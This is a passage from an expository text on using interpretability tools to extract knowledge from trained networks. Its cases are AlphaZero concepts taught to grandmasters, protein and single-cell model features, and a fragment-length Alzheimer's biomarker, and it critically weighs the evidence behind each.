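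However, part of the contrast comes from the tests. Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT on the task it had learned, by editing its activations. Vafa and colleagues tested whether orbit networks would apply the Newtonian state to new tasks after further training, and Othello networks also did poorly on this kind of test. A fairer comparison would be to edit the force represented inside an orbit network. If the network uses Newton's law, doubling that force should double the bend in the planet's predicted path. Both replies to Vafa and colleagues rely mainly on probes, which can't settle whether the network uses the law.

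The two clear recoveries of Newton's force also relied on people who already knew some mechanics. Lemos and colleagues built in two of Newton's laws of motion, and Liu and colleagues limited the network's history to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Researchers studying an unfamiliar phenomenon would lack this knowledge, and choosing the most accurate network could mislead them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the networks with longer histories made better long-range predictions, so a researcher who went by accuracy alone would have kept the networks that represented ellipses and discarded the one that represented the force.

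## Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

Nobody knows the best plan in most chess positions, so a strong chess network may contain ideas about the game that no person has had. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title.

### What only the machine knows

The researchers describe chess knowledge as two overlapping sets, M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains shared ideas, such as the importance of a safe king. H − M is the knowledge only people have, and M − H is the knowledge only machines have. Their main example of M − H comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised him and the commentators.

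A machine can beat people just by calculating faster, without using any ideas that are new to them. Schut and colleagues excluded that advantage and looked for new ideas and new ways of using familiar ones. A concept in M − H may therefore combine ideas that every grandmaster knows.

In this study, a concept is *novel* if it is in M − H. It is *teachable* if a person or program that lacks it can learn it from examples and use it on new problems. Concepts with only one of these properties would be easy to find. The fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, is teachable, but people already know it. A quirk of a single position may be novel, but learning it wouldn't help anyone with other positions.

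McGrath and colleagues had already studied the overlap between human chess knowledge and AlphaZero's. They tested 116 chess concepts of their own, along with parts of Stockfish's scoring formula, on positions from a large archive of games. Many of these concepts became readable from the network only after about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. In the trained network, their readability usually stopped improving after the first 10 of its 20 blocks of layers.

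Some results suggested that AlphaZero's concepts only partly overlap with human ones. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely. In 12 positions, a probe for Stockfish's total score gave a figure far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, so AlphaZero's activations may already have reflected the capture. But a probe for a human concept can't identify what the network represents instead.

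### Finding the direction behind a plan

Schut and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and settles on one line of play. The researchers took this line and a worse one from the same tree, and recorded the network's activations at each position along both. They then looked for a direction *v* that separates the two lines:

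minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and the worse line, and *T* is the length of the lines. Keeping ‖*v*‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*) small tends to leave most entries at zero, as in the training of an SAE.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this inequality, so the difference between the two sides needs to be at least some positive amount, say 1. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, and that subtracting the worse line's activations from the better line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 3) after two. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives a difference of 1 both times. The vector (0, 1, 0.67) also gives a difference of about 1 both times, but its entries add up to 1.67 instead of 0.5. The method would choose the first vector, which uses a single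 neuron.

The inequality suits plans that increase something, such as the activity of a player's pieces. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary. To make a chance result less likely, they also compared the chosen line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

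The researchers wanted difficult ideas, so they used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so it would be expected to take about 61% of the points in a match between them. The stronger version had learned late in training whatever the weaker one lacked.

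The researchers also had to choose which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions each set of activations covered, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and forecasting results, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In a later layer that helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs showed no such gap (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's games did not simply contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues therefore searched these two layers.

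A direction can separate good lines from bad ones without representing a meaningful concept. AlphaZero chooses the line it rates more highly, so a direction that only tracked who was winning would satisfy the inequality in almost every position. Another direction might fit only the position it came from. The researchers therefore needed ways to remove such candidates.

### Teaching another network

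They first tested whether a weaker network could learn each candidate concept. For this they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the candidate direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It had to understand chess but not the concept. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that picked the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They then trained the student to reduce

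loss = Σ KL(π_T(*x*), π_S(*x*))

where the sum runs over the teaching prototypes *x*. The teacher's probabilities for each possible move are π_T(*x*), and the student's are π_S(*x*). KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. After the lessons, the researchers counted how often the student and teacher chose the same move in the test prototypes.

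A student might improve by copying a much stronger player on any positions, so Schut and colleagues trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These copies improved much less than the ones that studied prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play.

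The comparison shows that the prototypes were good teaching material, but it doesn't show that the students learned only the concept. Students that had studied prototypes also did better on random positions than those that had studied random positions, so part of what they learned must have been useful well beyond the concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, so it doesn't measure how many a suitable student failed to learn.

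### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took the activations from grandmasters' games and calculated a set of perpendicular directions *u*ʰ that describes them, then did the same for AlphaZero's games to get *u*ᵃ. The novelty score of a concept *v* compares how well it can be rebuilt from the first *k* directions of each set:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ *u*ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ *u*ᵢᵃ‖²

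The coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ bring each weighted sum of directions as close to *v* as possible. The first term is the error that remains when the directions come from human games, and the second is the error when they come from AlphaZero's games.

For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8) and *k* be 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), its closest multiple to *v* is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), it matches *v* exactly, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

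The researchers preferred this score to asking experts, because almost any new chess idea is related to a familiar one and people could argue endlessly about whether it counts as new. But the score only measures what happens in people's games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up or avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The candidate concepts also came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which gave its directions an advantage. The grandmasters' failure to find many of the moves is more direct evidence of novelty.

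### A bishop that takes two moves instead of one

A puzzle for one concept came from the opening of a game. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, near the centre, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the central squares. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to g5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

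Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it leaves the black king less protected, although White seems to have wasted a move. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six points together, and they normally sacrifice a queen only for an immediate gain such as checkmate. Here White just continues to develop its pieces and stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if the black pawn were not on h6.

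AlphaZero's way of combining two standard ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, surprised the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called part of that plan "not natural". He or she solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

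Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages and restrict the opponent, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common, or why these applications of known principles form a separate concept for AlphaZero. They also calculated how the concept's direction related to directions for known chess ideas. It was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which both fit the puzzles, but neither idea is specific enough for a player to work out when to put the bishop on g5.

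### The grandmasters' scores

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and predicted continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles shared one. They randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the study, gave the players' scores as percentages. They rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The later journal version gives the number of puzzles:

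| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

The journal version still gives the fourth player a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's score of 44% (7 of 16) better than a score of 7 of 15. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle after the lesson than before. Together, the four players solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 afterwards.

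With so few puzzles, luck can change an individual score a lot. A player who has a one in three chance of solving each puzzle, and who learns nothing between two sets of 12, would still solve at least two more puzzles in the second set about a quarter of the time. The results of the second, third and fourth grandmasters are therefore weak evidence individually, though the fact that all four grandmasters improved adds some support.

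Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance, and 0.12 seems too small. Eight rises and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3, calculated in the usual way from the 13 concepts. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero instead of about seven. It might still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies.

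In one example from the preprint, a grandmaster did not seem to learn the concept. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, a pawn advance to g4, but missed a pawn advance to a4 in another. This failure is hard to interpret because there were only four puzzles before the lesson and four after it. The second puzzle may have been harder, or the two may have had less in common than AlphaZero's activations suggested. Schut and colleagues also mention that overthinking may have affected the players' scores.

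### What the grandmasters may have learned

The scores measure how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move, though in some positions another move may be nearly as good. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so agreement with it is a reasonable sign of good play, but the study did not test whether the grandmasters later won more games.

A more serious problem is that the players might have improved without learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions that involved strange retreats and long-term sacrifices, a player could do better on the next dozen puzzles just by distrusting the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unobvious moves and so should be less open to priming than weaker players. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests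 that even elite players could still change what they looked for.

A control group could have separated the explanations. The student networks had one, copies trained on random positions, but the researchers describe none for the grandmasters. They could have shown some players AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising positions that had no concept in common. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, they could also have tested players on puzzles from concepts they hadn't studied. If the players improved just as much on those, the lesson would have taught a general habit. A general habit is a real possibility, because studying one concept's prototypes also improved the student networks' play in random positions.

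Each puzzle took a long time to analyse, world champions have little time to give, and nobody knew beforehand which concepts a person could learn, so the researchers chose to try as many concepts as possible. They call the result a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson, so that the players can find out why their preferred plan fails.

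Other researchers can't easily repeat the work because AlphaZero's code, its games, and the grandmasters' individual answers are not public. Poupart looked for the same kind of concept in Leela Chess Zero, which anyone can download. He trained a simple classifier on his SAE's features to tell positions in the better line from positions in the worse one. It scored 0.58, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The features therefore captured little of what made one plan better than another, and he did not test whether people could learn from them.

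Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this would not show that AlphaZero uses the direction *v* to choose its moves, because neither filter tests whether changing the activation along *v* changes the move. This hardly matters to a chess player, since the quality of a plan doesn't depend on how the network produced it. Chess is unusually convenient in this respect because players can check a plan by playing out the position, while a biologist has no such way to check a surprising idea from a network.

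### What Go players learned without interpretability

Professional Go players have learned from machines without anyone looking inside a network. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any person to compare each move with its alternatives. The quality of the professionals' moves rose after programs overtook them in 2016. The players also more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

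This evidence covers real games and a whole profession, which the study of four grandmasters could not. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the researchers compared periods of history instead of assigning some players to study with programs. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' most frequent moves without understanding them. Still, the results suggest that experts can gain a lot from a program's moves and its estimates of who is ahead.

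Chess players may also have been adopting AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues note that other researchers have asked whether this is happening, and that the book *Game Changer* had analysed some of those ideas in detail. People who write such books look for patterns they can recognise, so they are more likely to find ideas close to those people already have. Schut and colleagues hoped to avoid this bias by searching AlphaZero's activations.

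The grandmasters in the study, however, saw only positions and good moves, as Go players do when they study with a program, and not AlphaZero's activations. The researchers used the activations to choose which positions to group together. Measuring the value of that choice would require comparing players who study AlphaZero's prototypes with players who spend the same time on examples a good coach picked from AlphaZero's games. If both groups improved equally, the search through the network would have added nothing to the teaching.

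### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles also let the researchers avoid putting the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will make it sound like an old one, because the words already have meanings. For example, "provoke a weakness, then sacrifice for long-term gain" sounds like textbook advice, yet a grandmaster who had surely read such textbooks missed the move. The researchers suggest that a new concept may need a new term.

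Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, has since tried this with language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines should share new words for concepts that existing words fit poorly. They say a useful word has to be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. Chess players, for example, already use "zugzwang" instead of explaining each time that a player would be safe if only they did not have to move.

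Adding a word to a language model is simple, because each word enters the network as a list of numbers. The researchers give the new word its own list and train only that list. The training examples show how the model should respond when its instructions contain the new word. To demonstrate the method, they made one word that let them control the length of the model's answers and another that made repeated answers to the same question differ more.

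*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up by Hewitt, Kim and two colleagues, extended the method to concepts such as flattery and deliberately wrong answers. The researchers also asked the model to define its new words. Because a model can easily invent a plausible definition, they tested each one by substituting it for the new word in the instructions and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed. The researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affected the model much as a new word did, although a person would see no connection between the two.

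Machine-only synonyms are a small sign that the model organises language differently than people do. But people already had the concepts of length, variety, flattery and wrong answers before they trained the new words, so these concepts belong to the overlap between M and H. To name one of AlphaZero's concepts in this way, researchers would have to start with a concept that no person had chosen. They would then have to show that people who learned the word could recognise new cases of the concept, including cases where it leads to a different move from the one in the examples.

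## From a model's features to findings in biology

Researchers get from a trained model to a finding in biology in four steps. They find a feature in the model, compare it with what biologists already know, use it to predict something about proteins, cells or patients, and test the prediction on new data.

A finding from a model's features may be a rediscovery, a new correlation or a new mechanism. In the 1980s, for example, doctors noticed that most people with stomach ulcers carried a certain bacterium, which was a new correlation. Later work showed that the bacterium inflames the stomach lining and that ulcers usually heal for good once antibiotics kill it, which supported a mechanism. Finding the same link in a network today would be a rediscovery.

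### Matching protein features to known biology

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. A protein language model learns to predict missing letters in millions of these strings. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2. They identified up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Because there were at most 143 of these concepts, many features must have corresponded to the same one.

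To match features to concepts, researchers treat each feature as a detector. They choose a threshold, mark every amino acid where the feature's activation exceeds it, and compare the marks with a database. Suppose a feature marks 40 amino acids, of which 30 bind zinc, and the database lists 60 that bind zinc. The feature's precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and its recall is 30/60 = 0.5. The usual score combines the two:

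F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.6

In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of proteins together with the small molecules (ligands) that bind to them. They counted a concept as found if some feature scored at least 0.5. At the better of two layers, they found 29.1% of the concepts when they scored every amino acid, and 53.2% under a more lenient rule that let a feature mark only part of a structure.

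The researchers also looked for the features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a protein and a ligand bind. With 291 of 16,384 features, they could account for about half of the variation in these estimates. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer were active on ligands, and the researchers could not match these features to specific concepts because they had very few ligand annotations. Identifying the concepts would help explain Boltz-2's estimates, but biologists would still need measurements of real binding to learn whether the features explain that too.

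As in other networks, a feature that matches nothing known might be a discovery, a shortcut or an artefact of the SAE. In proteins, it might also reflect shared ancestry. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents proteins with both general features and features specific to one protein family. Members of a family share an ancestor and so have many traits in common, and a feature that is active only in that family could correspond to any of those traits.

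Discarding features that fail to recur across SAEs doesn't fully solve this problem, because it can remove biologically meaningful ones. In their study of Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook found a feature that was active on the histidine in the amino acid sequence histidine–arginine–aspartate. It was active in nine of the 23 instances of this sequence in their data, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contained the sequence. This feature and four that detected zinc-binding sites had some of the clearest biological meanings in the study, yet all five fell below the researchers' threshold for stability across random seeds.

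These protein studies found things biologists already knew. Onkar Gujral, whose SAE study found features for protein families and metabolic processes, told MIT News that people could learn new biology by opening up the models "when the models get a lot more powerful".

### A description for every feature

In May 2026, the non-profit research organisation Biohub (2026) announced a more powerful protein model, ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters. For each amino acid, an SAE rewrites the 2,560 numbers produced by one late layer as a combination of 64 features from a set of 16,384. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote a biological description of every feature.

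Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, list the categories of these descriptions. The largest are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and protein domains (2,254), while 1,189 features concern catalysis. These counts reflect how the agents classified the features, and Hu, Cheng and colleagues don't report how many descriptions agree with known annotations. Jedryszek and Crook tested 16 claims about an amino acid's surroundings, and five did not pass. Even a much lower failure rate would leave hundreds of the 16,384 descriptions wrong.

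Researchers also choose the number of features. According to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, a dictionary with few features may have one for all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub trained versions with 8,192 to 131,072 features and wrote descriptions for the features in one of them.

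Hu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the features carry information about what enzymes do. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists sort them by reaction into seven classes with many subclasses. The researchers recorded the 64 most active features for each of 4,868 microbial enzymes, trained a simple classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest:

| Method | Correct subclass, out of 161 |
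|---|---|
| Runs of three amino acids | 57.3% |
| ESMC features, active or not | 78.9% |
| BLAST, a search for similar known sequences | 80.5% |
| ESMC features, with their strengths | 85.6% |

BLAST found no similar sequence for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. For these, the correct subclass was among the classifier's top five guesses 62.1% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers left a whole subclass out of training and predicted only the main class. Predictions from the features were correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for predictions from runs of amino acids and 14.3% for guessing.

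The features therefore contain information about function that a search for similar sequences misses. But the classifier used only the features' activations, so it would have scored the same if every description had been wrong. The description of the feature most informative about hydrolases, one of the seven classes, mentions the chemical machinery of certain hydrolases. By the paper's measure, this feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in the sample is a hydrolase, so it can't account for much of the classifier's success by itself.

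The same paper lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. The researchers chose them by searching for enzyme-related words in the names of the proteins' known domains, without using the SAE features. The candidates have not yet been tested experimentally.

Biohub's own laboratory results come from proteins its researchers designed to bind five targets that matter in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36 to 88% of the compact designs bound, as did 15 to 29% of those based on antibodies. This is good evidence that the models have learned a lot about how proteins fit together, but it doesn't test whether a particular unmatched feature corresponds to anything in nature. The notes to an interview on Latent Space mention using SAEs to find "novel features that predict unknown biology", but Biohub's announcement reports no experiment that confirmed such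 a feature.

The results that come closest to new findings are from the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Biohub says the map reveals connections missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* explains that the map groups proteins by their learned features rather than by sequence alone. It can therefore group distant relatives together, but also unrelated proteins that evolved the same trait independently. Biologists need other evidence to tell whether newly connected proteins are related.

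### Genes that are active together

Nearly all the cells in a person's body contain the same genes but use them to different degrees. Researchers measure this by counting the RNA copies of each gene in a single cell. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on such counts from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer takes in a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT takes in the activity levels themselves.

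Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on every layer of both models, which gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov describes the Geneformer figure as a minimum number of biological concepts in the model, but it is the total from separate dictionaries for 18 layers. Kendiukhov gave each dictionary 4,608 features, four times the length of the layer's list of 1,152 numbers.

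To match a feature to known biology, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and compared them with five databases. If a database lists 100 of 20,000 genes as involved in cell division, 20 random genes would include one of them only about a tenth of the time, so finding five among a feature's 20 genes would be a clear match. In each Geneformer layer, 45 to 59% of the features matched at least one known process or relationship, compared with 29 to 34% in each scGPT layer.

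Some of these features also affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features one at a time and compared the effect on genes in each feature's labelled process with the effect on other genes. The median effect was 2.36 times as large for genes in the labelled process. The same test on scGPT found no difference, but Kendiukhov had to use placeholder values for the genes' activity, which may have hidden a real difference.

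None of this shows that the models represent which genes control which. Two genes can be active together even if neither controls the other. If gene A switches on both B and C, then the activity of B and C will rise and fall together, but switching off B won't affect C. A model could use B to predict C very well without any information about A's role.

Kendiukhov tested for that information with a published experiment on K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. The experimenters had used a technique called CRISPR interference to turn down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes. Of these, 48 produce *transcription factors*, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, and a database called TRRUST lists many of the genes they control. The test had three steps:

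1. Run 20 cells for each turned-down gene through Geneformer, and find the SAE features whose activations differ clearly from those in untreated cells.
2. List the genes on which those features are most active.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether this list contains more of its known targets than chance would predict.

At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model's activations usually reflected that something had happened to the cell. But the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

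The SAE might have failed because it was trained only on K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained other SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The best of these matched 5 of the 48 transcription factors, but none of the three that the original SAE had matched. These few matches may be due to chance, since two or three of the 48 would be expected to match by luck if each had a 5% chance of doing so.

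Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck, but this control does not fully support that conclusion. The second set of SAEs had the same design as the first, and the test covered only Geneformer. It also still relied on the same small samples of cells and on TRRUST, which includes only a fraction of real regulatory links. A companion study provides some independent support. It found that attention in both models reflected which genes are active together and added nothing to predictions of regulation.

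Even a better score would have been hard to interpret. Geneformer was given cells that had already responded to the treatment, so its features for the target genes could have changed just because the input did. A more direct test would give the model an untreated cell, lower one transcription factor in the input, and measure whether the model's predictions for that factor's targets change.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells to avoid relying on the incomplete database. They designed the regulatory network for 128 artificial genes, so they knew every true link. They then trained a version of scGPT, with a second network attached, to predict what happens when one gene changes. The model's predictions distinguished the changes from one another with a score of 0.962 out of 1. But their average error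 across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average response every time. As with Geneformer, a model's output can identify a change without giving its effects correctly.

The same researchers also traced which real genes supported the models' identification of cell types. These genes included known markers of each type more often than the most active genes did, which is another rediscovery of known biology. The researchers warn that such conclusions depend strongly on the choice of biological reference, baseline and definition of chance.

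### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported a result that reached the last step, a test on new people. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between types of cell. The fragments also vary in length, partly because DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins that protect it from being cut. The DNA wound around one cluster, plus a short stretch linking it to the next, is 167 chemical letters long, so fragments are often that length.

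The biotechnology company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with up to 7 billion parameters, to analyse such DNA. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. To detect Alzheimer's, the company trained a classifier on the model's activations for blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

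Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer. To find out which mattered to the diagnosis, the researchers trained an SAE on that layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's influence. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The post doesn't describe removing length information and measuring the effect on the diagnosis, so the evidence that the classifier relied on length rests on gradient estimates and correlations.

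The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that did not need Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the 81 people. They tested the classifier on 25 people from the separate OPTIMA cohort, which differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

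They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Information in the classifier | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
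| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

If the 25 people consisted of 12 patients and 13 others, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one other person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier scored the patient higher in about 122 of them. With so few people, a few unusual patients could change the AUROC considerably. The confidence intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, and the post gives no interval for the difference between them. The claim that fragment length generalised better is promising but weakly supported. The comparison also used Goodfire's own classifiers for methylation and cell type, not the ones from earlier studies.

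Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire develops the interpretability platform that its researchers used, and Prima Mente developed the model. They published the study on Goodfire's website, not in a peer-reviewed journal. Prima Mente's training data are proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work from the beginning. Goodfire acknowledges that the groups were small and came from a limited population, and says tests in larger groups are under way.

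Researchers have studied fragment length for years as a way to detect cancer, and Goodfire cites a 2019 paper on the subject. Goodfire claims its result is new because nobody had systematically applied the method to Alzheimer's. The result is therefore a possible new correlation, though another researcher could also have found it by borrowing the idea from cancer research. Goodfire says interpretability is useful here because it helps researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. Researchers could measure that benefit by comparing the signals chosen from Pleiades with those an expert would choose without it.

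A marker can be useful for diagnosis without revealing the cause of a disease. Short DNA fragments might be a consequence of Alzheimer's, if cells die differently in people who have it. They might also reflect medicines that patients take, or differences in how clinics collected and stored the blood. The researchers tried to reduce such differences by ranking the measurements within each person, and the result held in a second group, which makes it less likely that it was specific to one clinic. But they acknowledge that fragment length could still predict the disease for reasons unrelated to its biology.

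They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. This suggests that the classifier doesn't simply detect brain damage in general, but it doesn't show what the classifier does detect. Some of the selected regions lie near genes that may be relevant to Alzheimer's, but the researchers say further work must establish whether those regions regulate the genes. Establishing a mechanism would require experiments that show how the disease changes the fragments, or how whatever shortens them contributes to the disease.

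### Fish fins and butterfly wings

Biologists can check a visual feature much more easily than a pattern in blood, because they can look at the animal. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs could find traits that experts already knew, to prepare for a search for new ones. The team used DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels.

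They trained SAEs on DINOv3's activations for about 56,000 photographs of fish, then compared the features with a separate 4,600 photographs in which people had outlined ten body parts. For seven of the ten, such as the head and the dorsal fin, at least one feature met the researchers' fairly lenient standard for a match. Common parts were easier to find than rare ones. This matters for discovery because traits that nobody has noticed are likely to be small or rare.

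Their second test concerned *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, have evolved wing patterns so alike that they are hard to tell apart, though specialists know some small differences. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 images and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species:

selectivity = 2 × |*U*/(*n*₁*n*₂) − 0.5|

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of images of each species, and *U*/(*n*₁*n*₂) is the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the first species. This share is the AUROC, the same measure as in the Alzheimer's study. A feature that is more active on *erato* in 90% of pairs has a selectivity of 0.8, as does one that is more active on *melpomene* in 90% of pairs.

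The researchers did this for three pairs of look-alike subspecies. A co-author who specialises in the butterflies' wing patterns then examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Three to five of them matched known traits, always including the top one. The top features corresponded to the fringe of the hindwing in one pair, the shape of the rays on the hindwing in another, and the position of a red patch on the forewing in the third.

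The ranking also showed that the *melpomene* image scoring highest for the shape of the rays was a mislabeled *erato*. This finding concerns only one specimen, but it corrected an error in the collection, rather than recovering a trait that the researchers had set out to find again.

Otherwise the results are rediscoveries, and Beattie and colleagues leave the search for new traits to future work. That search would naturally start with the high-ranking features that the specialist did not recognise. Such a feature might reflect a real difference between the subspecies or the way a museum lit and photographed them. If it also separated the subspecies in photographs from another collection, it would be a new correlation. Biologists would have to learn which genes produce the difference, and whether it affects the butterflies' survival or choice of mates, to find a mechanism.

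## Understanding and control as different aims

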